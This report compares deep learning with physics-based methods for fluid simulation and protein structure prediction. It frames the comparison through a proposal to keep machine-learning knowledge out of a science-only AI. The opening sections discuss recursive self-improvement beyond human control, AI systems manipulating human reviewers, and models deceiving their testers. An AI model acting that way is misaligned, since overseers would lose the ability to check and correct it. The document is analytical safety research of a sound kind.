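# Performance gaps between deep learning and physics-based scientific methods

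## The proposal to withhold machine-learning knowledge, and the methods compared

Scientists often have to predict how a physical system will behave, such as which shape a protein folds into, what the weather will be in six days, or how strongly the atoms in a crystal push and pull on one another. For decades they relied on physics-based methods, which compute the answer from physical equations or from a formula for the system's energy. More recently, many researchers have turned to deep learning, which fits a neural network with many layers to a large body of data and then uses the network to predict the answer directly. The performance gap is the difference in accuracy, or in the computation needed to reach the same accuracy, between the best deep-learning method and the best method that doesn't use deep learning.

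The size of the performance gap between deep learning and physics-based methods helps biologists and forecasters choose their tools, and it also matters to people who work on AI safety. One idea in that field is to build an AI system that does useful science but has no knowledge of machine learning, the family of techniques that includes deep learning, so that it cannot design more powerful AI. Such a system could not readily invent its own protein-predicting network, so it would have to use physics-based methods or networks that people supply. It would lose little where the gap is narrow, but it may lose much of its value as a scientist where the gap is wide. The gap therefore gives a first estimate of the loss, although the estimate is only as good as the baseline, the method against which researchers compare the new one.

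### AI systems that build AI systems

The proposal addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one still, until people can no longer follow or control what happens. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the concept to a 1965 remark by the mathematician I. J. Good and says that it stayed abstract for half a century. In a small test, he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch with whatever computing power it had available. The system trained a small model without instructions on how to proceed or further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried a range of changes and evaluated them, apparently with some success.

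The resulting model was poor, which Conitzer attributes mainly to its small scale. He takes the test as evidence that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but says it does not show that AI can find radically new ideas. Company reports also point to partial automation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the company means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find that AI companies do not report systematically on how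 much of their progress comes from ideas that AI produced, so outsiders cannot measure how far automation has gone.

### Hubinger's STEM AI

The best-known proposal for a science-only system, STEM AI, predates these developments. Hubinger (2020) describes it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those subjects.

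The restriction is meant to keep the model from learning how people think. Hubinger takes the argument for this from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their example is an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city, which people then review and approve. If the system has a good model of human judgement, their approval is weak evidence that the design is good, because a design that merely looks good to people may be easier to produce. Approval is much stronger evidence if the system knows about transit but nothing about its judges. Kumar and Garrabrant add that little would need to change for a system with an accurate model of people to start manipulating them, so a programming error could do more harm. They concede that a system can never be completely kept from learning about people, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever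 set it.

Hubinger judges each proposal on alignment, meaning whether the system will pursue the goals its builders want, and on two questions about competitiveness.

A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system this way without losing that lead. For STEM AI, Hubinger thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. In 2020 he could already point to progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but he left open whether it would continue on harder problems.

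Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, since a system that can only do science is no use for most other work. But he argues that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI. A model whose safety depends on never reasoning about people also cannot help with the valuable job of aligning later AI systems with what people want, and Hubinger worries that its inventions could make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

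The proposal does not forbid deep learning. Machine learning is a branch of engineering and applied mathematics, so a model thoroughly educated in those subjects would presumably learn it. Hubinger points out that a model that considers only things inside its scientific sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. An AI system trying to predict a chemical reaction more accurately has an ordinary scientific reason to train a neural network, and the checks its developers ran on the original system would not automatically carry over to the new one. Hubinger regards this as a general problem for safety guarantees, and a particularly bad one for STEM AI.

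His own remedies let the model keep its knowledge of machine learning. Developers could try to prevent the model from containing any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow such processes but make sure that all of them are "myopic", meaning that they choose outputs by a fixed standard and disregard later consequences. Both remedies depend on developers being able to see what a network is computing and recognise the dangerous kind of computation.

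A page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI safety, explains why a plain ban on self-modification would not be enough either. The page, *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, describes an AI system built from algorithms that people understand, which might solve protein folding while people watch it continuously and keep it from improving itself. For comparison, people cannot rewire their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it. An AI system that cannot edit itself might similarly build a better thinking tool.

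### Keeping machine learning out

The stricter variant intervenes earlier, by withholding machine-learning knowledge from the AI system. A system that has never learned how to build a neural network, and cannot easily work it out, has no ready means of creating a more capable successor. Here, "restricted system" means an AI system that works only on science and engineering and has no knowledge of machine learning.

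MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes a very similar proposal. It imagines an international project with unlimited time and a firm commitment to stop at the first warning sign. The project would begin with a weak AI that reads medical papers and translates only the medical facts and ideas into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on that material alone. The translation is necessary because ordinary papers mention the wider world and reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. MIRI reasons that all knowledge makes a system more dangerous, but some kinds do so more than others. Computer programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would make it dangerous sooner than medicine would, so a project that left them out could push a medical AI further before trouble appeared.

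MIRI does not recommend building such a system. It calls the project extremely dangerous, says it would trust only a handful of people to run it, and would prefer that this kind of research stop altogether. Its main technical doubt is whether the AI would stay ignorant of machine learning. An AI that keeps getting better at medicine will also get better at reasoning in general, and a sufficiently powerful one could work out programming and machine learning for itself, as humanity did.

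*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes withholding the same knowledge for a different reason. It recommends that developers drop machine-learning papers and discussions of AI safety from the training text of general-purpose models, because a model that does not know how training works, or how people test it, will find it harder to deceive them. It claims that a model could almost certainly not derive this information from scratch. MIRI's warning about rediscovery applies to a sufficiently powerful intelligence, so the two positions are compatible as long as the model stays below some level of ability. Neither offers evidence of where that level lies. The value of a restricted system depends heavily on that level, because a system too weak to rediscover machine learning may also be too weak to do important science.

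The most obvious way to keep a subject out of a model is to remove the relevant text before training, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers must then classify every piece of training data, which is expensive and likely to produce some errors. Those errors may be tolerable, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can still work when some labels are wrong if developers use enough computing power for training.

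Removing the knowledge after training looks harder than withholding it. Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024) quotes Microsoft researchers who compare it to taking specific ingredients out of a baked cake. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a model may also rebuild a deleted ability by recombining the harmless knowledge it still has.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of training data. The filtered models had not absorbed the dangerous material but could still use it when given it, for example through a search tool. If the same holds for machine-learning knowledge, the developers of a restricted system would have to control what it reads for as long as they used it.

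### Physics-based methods and deep learning

A physics-based method computes its answer from physical equations or an energy function, usually with some fitted parameters. In weather forecasting, for example, a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and starts from an estimate of the present wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It applies the equations of motion and heat to find the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast.

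Deep learning fits a neural network with many layers to data so that the network predicts the answer directly. For example, researchers might train a network on the chemical sequences of many thousands of proteins and the shapes that laboratories have measured for them. The network can then predict the shape of a new sequence without simulating how the protein folds. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes machine learning as a system that learns incrementally from examples.

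That gradual fitting is training. A network computes a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Suppose that the inputs x₁ to x_N are arrangements of atoms and that the targets y₁ to y_N are their energies, which researchers have already calculated by a slower method. A common measure of the network's error is the average squared difference

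L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f_w(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Training starts from more or less random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces L. In the simplest version, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Inference is the use of the trained network. The weights stay fixed, and the computer evaluates f_w once to get an energy for a new arrangement of atoms. The split between training and inference affects every comparison of how much computation the methods need. A network is trained once and then needs only inference for each use, whereas a physics-based method needs little or no training but must do its full computation on every run.

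Physics-based methods also learn from data. Rosetta, a long-established program for predicting protein structure, assembles candidate shapes from short fragments of known protein structures, and its energy function includes terms derived from the statistics of known structures. Weather models cannot resolve clouds smaller than a grid cell, so meteorologists represent them with simplified formulas and tune the coefficients against observations. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of a set of atoms, contains one term whose exact form is unknown. Chemists have proposed many approximations to it, and a popular one, B3LYP, includes three parameters fitted to measured data.

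Deep learning also draws on physics. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model, and the energies in the training example above would typically come from DFT. The difference between the two kinds of method is therefore one of degree. B3LYP uses three fitted numbers where theory leaves a gap, while a neural network has millions of fitted numbers and may take little more than its general form from theory.

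Curve fitting also blurs the boundary of a restricted system. Scientists in every field routinely fit curves to measurements, and students learn the squared-error formula in introductory statistics. A system that can fit three parameters already has the basic principle for fitting a million, so anyone withholding machine learning has to decide where ordinary data analysis stops.

How much a method gains from learning its answers from data may depend on how much usable theory its field has. *The Scientist and the Simulator*, a Latent Space essay on AI in science, argues that reasoning from theory is enough where the theory is rich, but that researchers need models that learn directly from data where theory is lacking. Proteins, weather and atoms differ in this respect, and the performance gap also takes a different form in each. For protein structure, the comparison is between Rosetta and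 AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, and the gap is in accuracy, meaning how closely the predicted shape matches the measured one. For medium-range weather forecasting, the comparison is between the weather services' physics-based models and neural networks such as GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, and it covers both accuracy and the computation each forecast requires. For atomic simulation, the comparison is between DFT and machine-learned potentials, which predict energies and forces from the positions of the atoms alone. Researchers usually fit these potentials to DFT results and want them to give the same answers, so the gap is in how much computation each method needs.

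## What makes a comparison fair

A restricted system could run the fastest physics-based program people know how to write, so a gap measured against a slow or outdated program overstates what the system would lose. A published gap reflects the methods themselves only if both methods do the same task, researchers score both against the same reference truth, the physics-based method is the strongest available, and any speed comparison is between equally accurate answers.

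Two methods do the same task if they start from the same information, predict the same quantity and cover the same range of cases. Comparing a network with general-purpose simulation software can easily break this condition. The software is built for many kinds of problem, so its designers gave up some speed for robustness, whereas the network handles only the narrow family of problems in its training data. A program written for that family alone would be a fairer comparison.

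Error is measured against a reference, so the choice of reference can determine which method looks better. Many networks learn from the output of a numerical solver, a program that solves physical equations approximately, usually on a grid. If researchers score both against that same output, the solver has zero error and the network cannot beat it. A research group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) advises lowering the solver's fidelity before making the comparison. Likewise, in atomic simulation, a potential trained on density functional theory (DFT) can at best equal DFT when DFT is the reference, even if both differ from what a laboratory would measure.

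A fair comparison also depends on the error measure. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, point out that mean squared error mostly reflects the large, slow motions of a flow and barely captures small, violent ones. A network can score well on it and still miss the extremes.

A fair comparison has to compare deep learning with the strongest numerical method, because the leading methods for some equations are orders of magnitude faster than less efficient ones. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) report in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, a review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which method will perform best on a given problem.

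Equal accuracy matters when comparing speed because a solver can nearly always run faster by being less accurate, for example by using a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim observe that if accuracy isn't held equal, the same method could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself.

### Speedup at matched error

The remedy is to fix the error and ask what each method costs. For an error e, the speedup at matched error is

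S(e) = C_classical(e) / C_network(e),

where C_classical(e) is the cost of the cheapest classical run with an error no larger than e, and C_network(e) is the cost of one run of a network with error e.

Suppose a solver on a fine grid takes 512 units of computing and a network takes 1, which makes the network 512 times faster. Suppose also that the network's error is 16 times the solver's, and that each halving of the grid's resolution cuts the solver's computing 8-fold and raises its error 4-fold. (In three dimensions, doubling the cell width in every direction leaves an eighth as many cells, and a 4-fold rise in error is typical of a common class of solvers.) Halving the resolution twice then raises the solver's error to match the network's and cuts its computing to 8 units, so at equal accuracy the network is 8 times faster.

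| Solver's grid | Solver's cost | Solver's error (fine grid = 1) | Speedup of a network with the same error and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Half resolution | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Quarter resolution | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Eighth resolution | 1 | 64 | 1 |

The solver here takes 512 × r^(−3/2) times as long as the network, where r is the solver's error divided by the fine grid's error. A network with 64 times the fine grid's error is therefore no faster than a solver with the same error, and a network with 256 times the fine grid's error takes 8 times as long as a solver that matches it.

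Even a matched speedup leaves out the cost of training the network and of producing its training data, often by running a classical solver a thousand times or more. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting the number of runs after which the network has repaid these costs:

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t(1 − 1/s)),

where C_data and C_train are the times needed to generate the data and train the network, t is the time the classical solver takes for one run at equal accuracy, and s is the matched speedup.

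Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, apply the same reasoning to the Fourier neural operator, a widely cited network that learns to map the starting state of a flow to its later states. Its inventors reported 0.005 seconds for a case that took their classical solver 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speedup. Their showcase application needed 30,000 such runs. With the network, the whole job took about 12 hours, nearly all of it spent generating data and training the network. The classical solver would have taken a little over 18 hours, so the overall speedup was about 1.5-fold. The two methods' answers also differed in accuracy, so the true speedup was probably smaller still.

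### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim studied how often researchers make such mistakes when they apply machine learning to partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. They limited their study to the equations of fluid flow, the best-known example, and closely related equations.

The reviewers began with every author they knew of in the field, went through the titles of everything those authors had published since 2016, and followed citations to two key papers. By the cut-off date of 1 April 2023, they had looked at 258 authors and 358 candidate articles. An article qualified if it used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed such as grid resolution, with that of a standard numerical method. Eighty-two articles qualified, all of which used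 neural networks. The review left out weather and climate. It also left out physics-informed neural networks, which represent the solution as a network and train it to satisfy the equation, because researchers already knew that these are slower than standard solvers.

Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim counted a baseline as weak if it was much less efficient than the state of the art, or if the article's main claim compared speeds without matching either accuracy or running time. When they were unsure, they generally gave the article the benefit of the doubt. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) had a weak baseline, two were doubtful, and 14 looked fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller gains.

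When ten of the comparisons were repeated with a stronger classical method, that method beat the network in seven. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but its claimed speedup of up to a thousandfold fell to sevenfold, with the network running on a graphics processor and the classical solver on a laptop.

The comparison for another well-known network matched accuracy properly, but the claimed 40- to 80-fold speedup depended on the choice of a slow type of solver. On a graphics processor, a spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of smooth waves, ran more than 80 times faster than that solver and slightly faster than the network. *Learning to correct spectral methods for simulating turbulent flows* (2022) had already reported that spectral solvers without a learned part did remarkably well against recent networks.

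McGreivy and Hakim did not choose the ten articles at random. They mostly picked highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where classical methods work best, so seven out of ten may exaggerate how often a network would lose. The count of 60 depends on their judgement about which solvers are efficient. They emailed every article's authors to invite corrections and received 15 replies covering 23 articles. Seven agreed, two added information and six disagreed. The replies led them to change seven entries in their results, which suggests that individual verdicts could be wrong, but 79% is too high for a few such errors to matter.

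Their evidence of reporting bias, the tendency to publish successes and leave out failures, is more mixed. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, from articles citing one influential paper, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Only four of the 82 articles in the main review reported that their network performed worse than the standard method.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles that claimed a win with 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their method was slower. The abstract mentioned relative speed in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second. This contrast is weaker than it looks because an article could enter the first group only if it reported a speed comparison somewhere, while the second group had no such requirement. Only seven of the 60 physics-informed articles gave relative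 speed at all, and five of those put it in the abstract, a rate close to that of the first group. Stronger evidence of reporting bias is that the other 53 did not mention relative speed, although their authors had run a standard solver to check accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

### Replies and later measurements

Brandstetter's reply in the same journal, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), accepts that fair comparison is a problem and calls for stronger benchmark problems for solvers of partial differential equations (PDEs). Brandstetter also co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations. McGreivy's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports Brandstetter's view that networks might do better on complex industrial problems. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had independently reached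 similar conclusions, called the review a good summary of why he had moved on to weather and climate.

Hoyer's move is a reason not to apply the 79% to other fields. A solver for a known fluid equation can be made as accurate as the available compute allows, so a network can improve on it only by using less compute. Protein shapes and the weather can be measured, and physics-based methods for predicting them have errors that a finer grid cannot fully remove. A network that learns from data can therefore be more accurate there as well as use less compute. Machine-learned potentials are closer to the fluid case because their usual reference is another calculation, DFT.

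Later measurements mostly support the review. Huang and colleagues timed a Fourier neural operator and a classical solver on Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material, and scored both against solutions on a grid twice as fine. On a grid of 512 by 512 cells, the network took about 9.5 milliseconds and the solver 437. This 46-fold speedup overstates the network's advantage, because its error came mainly from having too few training examples and the fine grid did little to reduce it. With 500 examples or fewer, the solver was at least as accurate on a 64-by-64 grid and took 8.9 milliseconds, less time than the network. The network did better on the 64-by-64 grid with 1,000 training examples, where it was 13 times faster but needed about 31,000 runs before it saved computing time overall. The hardware favoured the network, which ran on a graphics processor while the solver used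 a single processor core.

*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compared errors alone. The best of its 16 network configurations had an error of 0.030 after 20 steps and 0.316 after 80, while a direct simulation on a coarse 64-by-64 grid had errors of 0.0048 and 0.0101. Networks can still win under strict rules. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsened the numerical solver until its accuracy matched the network's and still found its network modestly faster, though it notes that many existing networks are slower than numerical solvers on this test.

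Comparisons can also be unfair to the network. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) built a classical solver that learns an equation's coefficients from data. Its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of standard networks. However, they gave the solver a list of possible terms that covered every equation in the test, while the networks had to learn from examples alone. They also generated some of the data with the same kind of solver. The result shows the value of knowing the equation's form, but the comparison breaks the condition that both methods start from the same information.

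### Blind tests and daily forecasts

Authors who choose their own benchmark control the task, the reference, the competing method and the measure of error. The choice of benchmark alone can reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues compared published scores for the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net, a network design from image analysis. The Fourier neural operator outperformed the U-Net on all eleven tasks in one collection of test problems, 43% of those in a second collection and 20% of those in a third.

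Biferale and Buzzicotti make a similar complaint about a two-dimensional flow that AI researchers often use as a test. The flow is smooth and comparatively easy, so success on it is little evidence of how well a method would handle real turbulence. They add that neighbouring snapshots of a flow are very similar, so if researchers split the snapshots at random into training and test sets, the network has in effect already seen much of the test set.

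*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues that a true comparison requires a test set that someone else withholds, because researchers who hold the answers to their own test set can retrain the network until the score looks good. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends that impartial third parties create the data and run the evaluation. McGreivy describes the underlying problem as a conflict of interest, because the people who evaluate AI models also benefit from the results.

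CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction that has run every two years since 1994, removes most of these choices. The organisers pick proteins whose structures are not yet public, research groups submit predictions, and assessors score every entry against the laboratory structure with the same measures. Weak baselines are also less likely, because the developers of rival methods can enter their own programs and have every reason to run them well. McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for other fields. They say a good challenge needs a problem that standard methods cannot solve or can solve only with great tedium, a way to check the answer, and agreement among scientists that solving it would be valuable.

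A daily operational forecast, which a weather service issues on schedule for public use, is strong evidence for similar reasons. Nobody can tune a model to weather that has not happened yet. The physics-based model in the comparison is the one the service relies on, and its staff have refined it for years. Each day also adds a new test, so one lucky week counts for little. A test on past weather is weaker, even when researchers leave the test year out of the training data, because they can still adjust the model after seeing the results. Even in a live forecast, the choice of what counts as the true weather can favour one model.

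Both kinds of test have limits. CASP ranks predictions by accuracy, so a group can win while using far more computing than its rivals, and a claim about speed still needs the matched-error calculation. A shared test can also narrow a field's attention. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* warns that communities with a common leaderboard have sometimes pursued one accuracy score at the expense of other scientifically desirable properties.

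## Predicting the structure of a single protein: Rosetta and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, cheaply from DNA. Measuring the shape is much slower, because it requires growing crystals and scattering X-rays from them, or using an electron microscope or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The prediction task is to compute the shape from the sequence.

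Any workable method for predicting a protein's structure has to limit which shapes it considers, because there are too many to try them all. If each residue (an amino acid within a chain) could take only three positions relative to its neighbour, a chain of 100 residues would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

### How CASP scores a prediction

In CASP's blind test, automatic servers have 72 hours to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and other groups usually have three weeks. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) lists 97 research groups and 215 methods in CASP14, the 2020 round. Assessors divided that round's proteins into 96 separately scored targets, many of them domains (parts of a chain that fold more or less independently). A target is easy if a related protein has a measured structure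 that can serve as a template. In the hardest class, called free modelling, no protein of known structure is detectably related to the target.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, looks at one carbon atom in the backbone of each residue, the alpha carbon. The formula is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of alpha carbons within 1 ångström of their true positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart. The scoring program lays the model over the laboratory structure separately for each limit, choosing the fit that brings the most residues within it.

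Suppose a model of a ten-residue protein has errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0, 3.5, 6.0 and 12.0 Å, with the same superposition used for all four distance limits. Four residues are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the GDT_TS score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. If the last error were 30 Å, the score would not change, but the root mean square deviation would rise from 4.6 to 9.8 Å. One misplaced end of the chain therefore cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good model. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves all four limits and would give this model 47.5.

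*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the 2018 round, gives a rule of thumb for interpreting model scores. A random model typically scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 has many of the atomic details right. Laboratory structures also contain errors, so a score of 100 is very unlikely, and the organisers treat anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

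### Rosetta

Rosetta comes from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. In *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* (2021), Liu, Wu and colleagues treat Rosetta's fragment assembly as the traditional approach to targets without a template.

Rosetta first divides the sequence into overlapping windows of three and nine residues. For each window, it searches a library of measured structures for stretches with a similar sequence and a similar expected local shape, such as a helix, and keeps at most a few hundred. The proteins that supply these fragments need not be related to the target, because a stretch of nine residues has only a limited range of likely shapes, and the library records which of them occur in real proteins.

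Assembly starts from a stretched-out chain. The program picks a window at random and gives it the backbone angles of one of its candidate fragments, which moves the whole chain beyond that point. It then calculates the change in energy, ΔE. The program always accepts a move that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is an adjustable number that acts as a temperature. It accepts a rise of 2 units 37% of the time when T is 2, but only 2% of the time when T is 0.5. A high T lets the chain escape from a poor shape, and lowering T step by step, which is called simulated annealing, lets it settle into a good one.

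The energy function estimates how plausible each shape is. In the first, coarse stage the program treats each side chain, the part that differs from one kind of amino acid to another, as a single ball. It favours compact shapes with the water-repelling residues on the inside, and it penalises overlaps. Several terms come from counting rather than from physical law. If two kinds of residue occur at a distance d in known proteins more often than chance would predict, that arrangement receives a low energy,

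E(d) = −ln(P_observed(d) / P_expected(d)),

so a pairing twice as common as chance gets −0.69. In a later stage the program fills in all the atoms and calculates the attraction and repulsion between them, their hydrogen bonds and the cost of burying an electric charge away from water. These terms are closer to textbook physics.

A single run usually gets stuck in a wrong shape. Rosetta therefore repeats the assembly thousands of times or more with different random choices, then selects a few of the results. It can choose the models with the lowest energy or the centre of the largest cluster of similar models. Clustering relies on independent runs seldom arriving at the same wrong shape.

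Rosetta's random moves may never bring together two strands that touch in the real protein but lie 80 residues apart in the sequence, and its energy function may rank a wrong shape above the right one. Both problems tend to grow with the length of the chain. *Modeling protein structures with the coarse grained UNRES force field* measures the effect of length for UNRES, another physics-based program, which simulates a simplified chain moving under a force field (a formula for the forces within the molecule). In CASP14, its GDT_TS was inversely proportional to the square root of chain length, so doubling the length lowered the score by about 29%. The same analysis gives a drop of about 7% for AlphaFold 2.

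*High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in CASP2, held in 1996, the best models of easy targets already scored above 80, but those of hard targets scored below 20. Fragment assembly improved predictions for hard targets, particularly small proteins, but large gains came only with a new source of information about which parts of the chain touch.

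### Contacts from related sequences

The information about which residues touch came from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually fold similarly even after their sequences have diverged. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch. A mutation that makes residue 12 bulkier may spoil the fit unless residue 80 becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. Co-evolution analysis lines up many related sequences in rows, so that each column holds the same position in every protein, and identifies pairs of columns that vary together as likely contacts.

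For about two decades the predictions were poor, largely because correlation also spreads indirectly. If residue 12 touches 80, and 80 touches 45, then 12 and 45 will vary together even if they are far apart. The remedy is to consider all the pairs at once. For three positions A, B and C, statisticians measure the direct link between A and C by the partial correlation

r_AC·B = (r_AC − r_AB r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)).

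If A and B correlate at 0.8, B and C at 0.8, and A and C at 0.64, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, and the apparent link between A and C is entirely indirect. Protein sequences consist of letters rather than numbers, so the programs fit a coupling strength for every pair of amino acid types at every pair of positions. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions and 400 amino acid combinations at each, so the model has almost two million fitted numbers. It has no layers, so it isn't deep learning, but for a restricted system it is a borderline case, like other large-scale curve fitting.

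CASP measures how often such predictions are right. On hard targets, the assessors take the most confident predictions for residues at least 24 places apart in the chain, one for every five residues in the protein, or 30 for a protein of 150 residues. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report in the 2018 overview that for many years about 20% of these were right. The best group reached 47% in CASP12 (2016), mainly through better statistics, although some groups also used machine learning.

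Programs such as Rosetta can use a predicted contact as an extra energy term that pulls the two residues together, so the random search doesn't have to find the pairing by chance. Pereira and colleagues report that this improved predictions for hard targets in CASP11 (2014), but the scores remained below those for targets with a relative of known structure. The method also needed at least several hundred related sequences, which many proteins didn't have. In CASP12, the accuracy of the best models still fell steeply as the targets became harder.

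### The first AlphaFold

Deep learning changed this in CASP13, in 2018. Several groups treated the table of contacts as an image, with a row and a column for each residue and a mark wherever two residues touch. They trained image-recognition networks to fill it in from the alignment and its co-evolution statistics. The precision of the best contact predictions rose to 70%, or 21 of the 30 in the example above. The networks also needed fewer related sequences than the purely statistical methods.

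DeepMind's first AlphaFold had the most accurate results overall. Its network predicted a probability for each range of distances between two residues, rather than just whether they were in contact. The program turned those probabilities into an energy function for that one protein, then folded the chain by gradient descent, repeatedly shifting its angles in the direction that lowered the energy. Like Rosetta, AlphaFold searched for the minimum of an energy function, but that function came mostly from the network's predictions. On the hardest targets, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, AlphaFold had a summed z-score (a measure of lead over other entrants) of 52.8, against 36.6 for the second-place group.

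The best models of hard targets in that round had an average GDT_TS of 62, according to *Topology Evaluation of Models for Difficult Targets in the 14th Round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021), which assessed hard targets from the round two years later. Pereira and colleagues give a higher average, 70, for the first AlphaFold on very difficult targets. By either figure, programs could now usually find the right fold for a protein with no known relative, but they often got the details wrong.

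### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind rebuilt the system for CASP14. AlphaFold 2's network predicts the positions of the atoms directly, whereas the first AlphaFold predicted distances for a separate folding program to use.

Like its predecessors, the program first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target and aligns them. It can also use the structures of related proteins as templates. From these it builds two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, or 10,000 entries for a chain of 100. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to encode how the two residues sit relative to each other.

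The Evoformer, a part of the network, then updates both tables many times. Patterns of change in the alignment alter the entries for pairs of residues, and those entries affect which parts of the alignment receive the most weight. The Evoformer also compares the three pairs formed by any three residues. If residues 12 and 80 are 5 Å apart and residues 80 and 45 are 6 Å apart, then residues 12 and 45 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. If their entry implies 30 Å, at least one of the three entries must be wrong. The network contains no equation for this distance limit, but its layers combine the three entries in a way that makes the limit easy to learn.

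The structure module converts the two tables into a shape. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle, starts with all the triangles at the same point, and predicts how far to move and turn each one. It repeats this several times and also predicts the angles of the side chains. Together, the triangles and angles give a position for every atom except hydrogen. During training, researchers compare the final positions with the laboratory structure and use the error to adjust the weights in the whole network, including the parts that read the alignment. In the first AlphaFold, training stopped at the predicted distances, so the network never learned from errors in the finished shape.

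After this first pass, the program feeds its results back in as additional input and runs the network again. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of structural modelling, reports that there are usually three of these recycling passes. They let the network correct the rough shape it has already built. Each of Rosetta's repeated runs instead starts afresh, without using results from the others.

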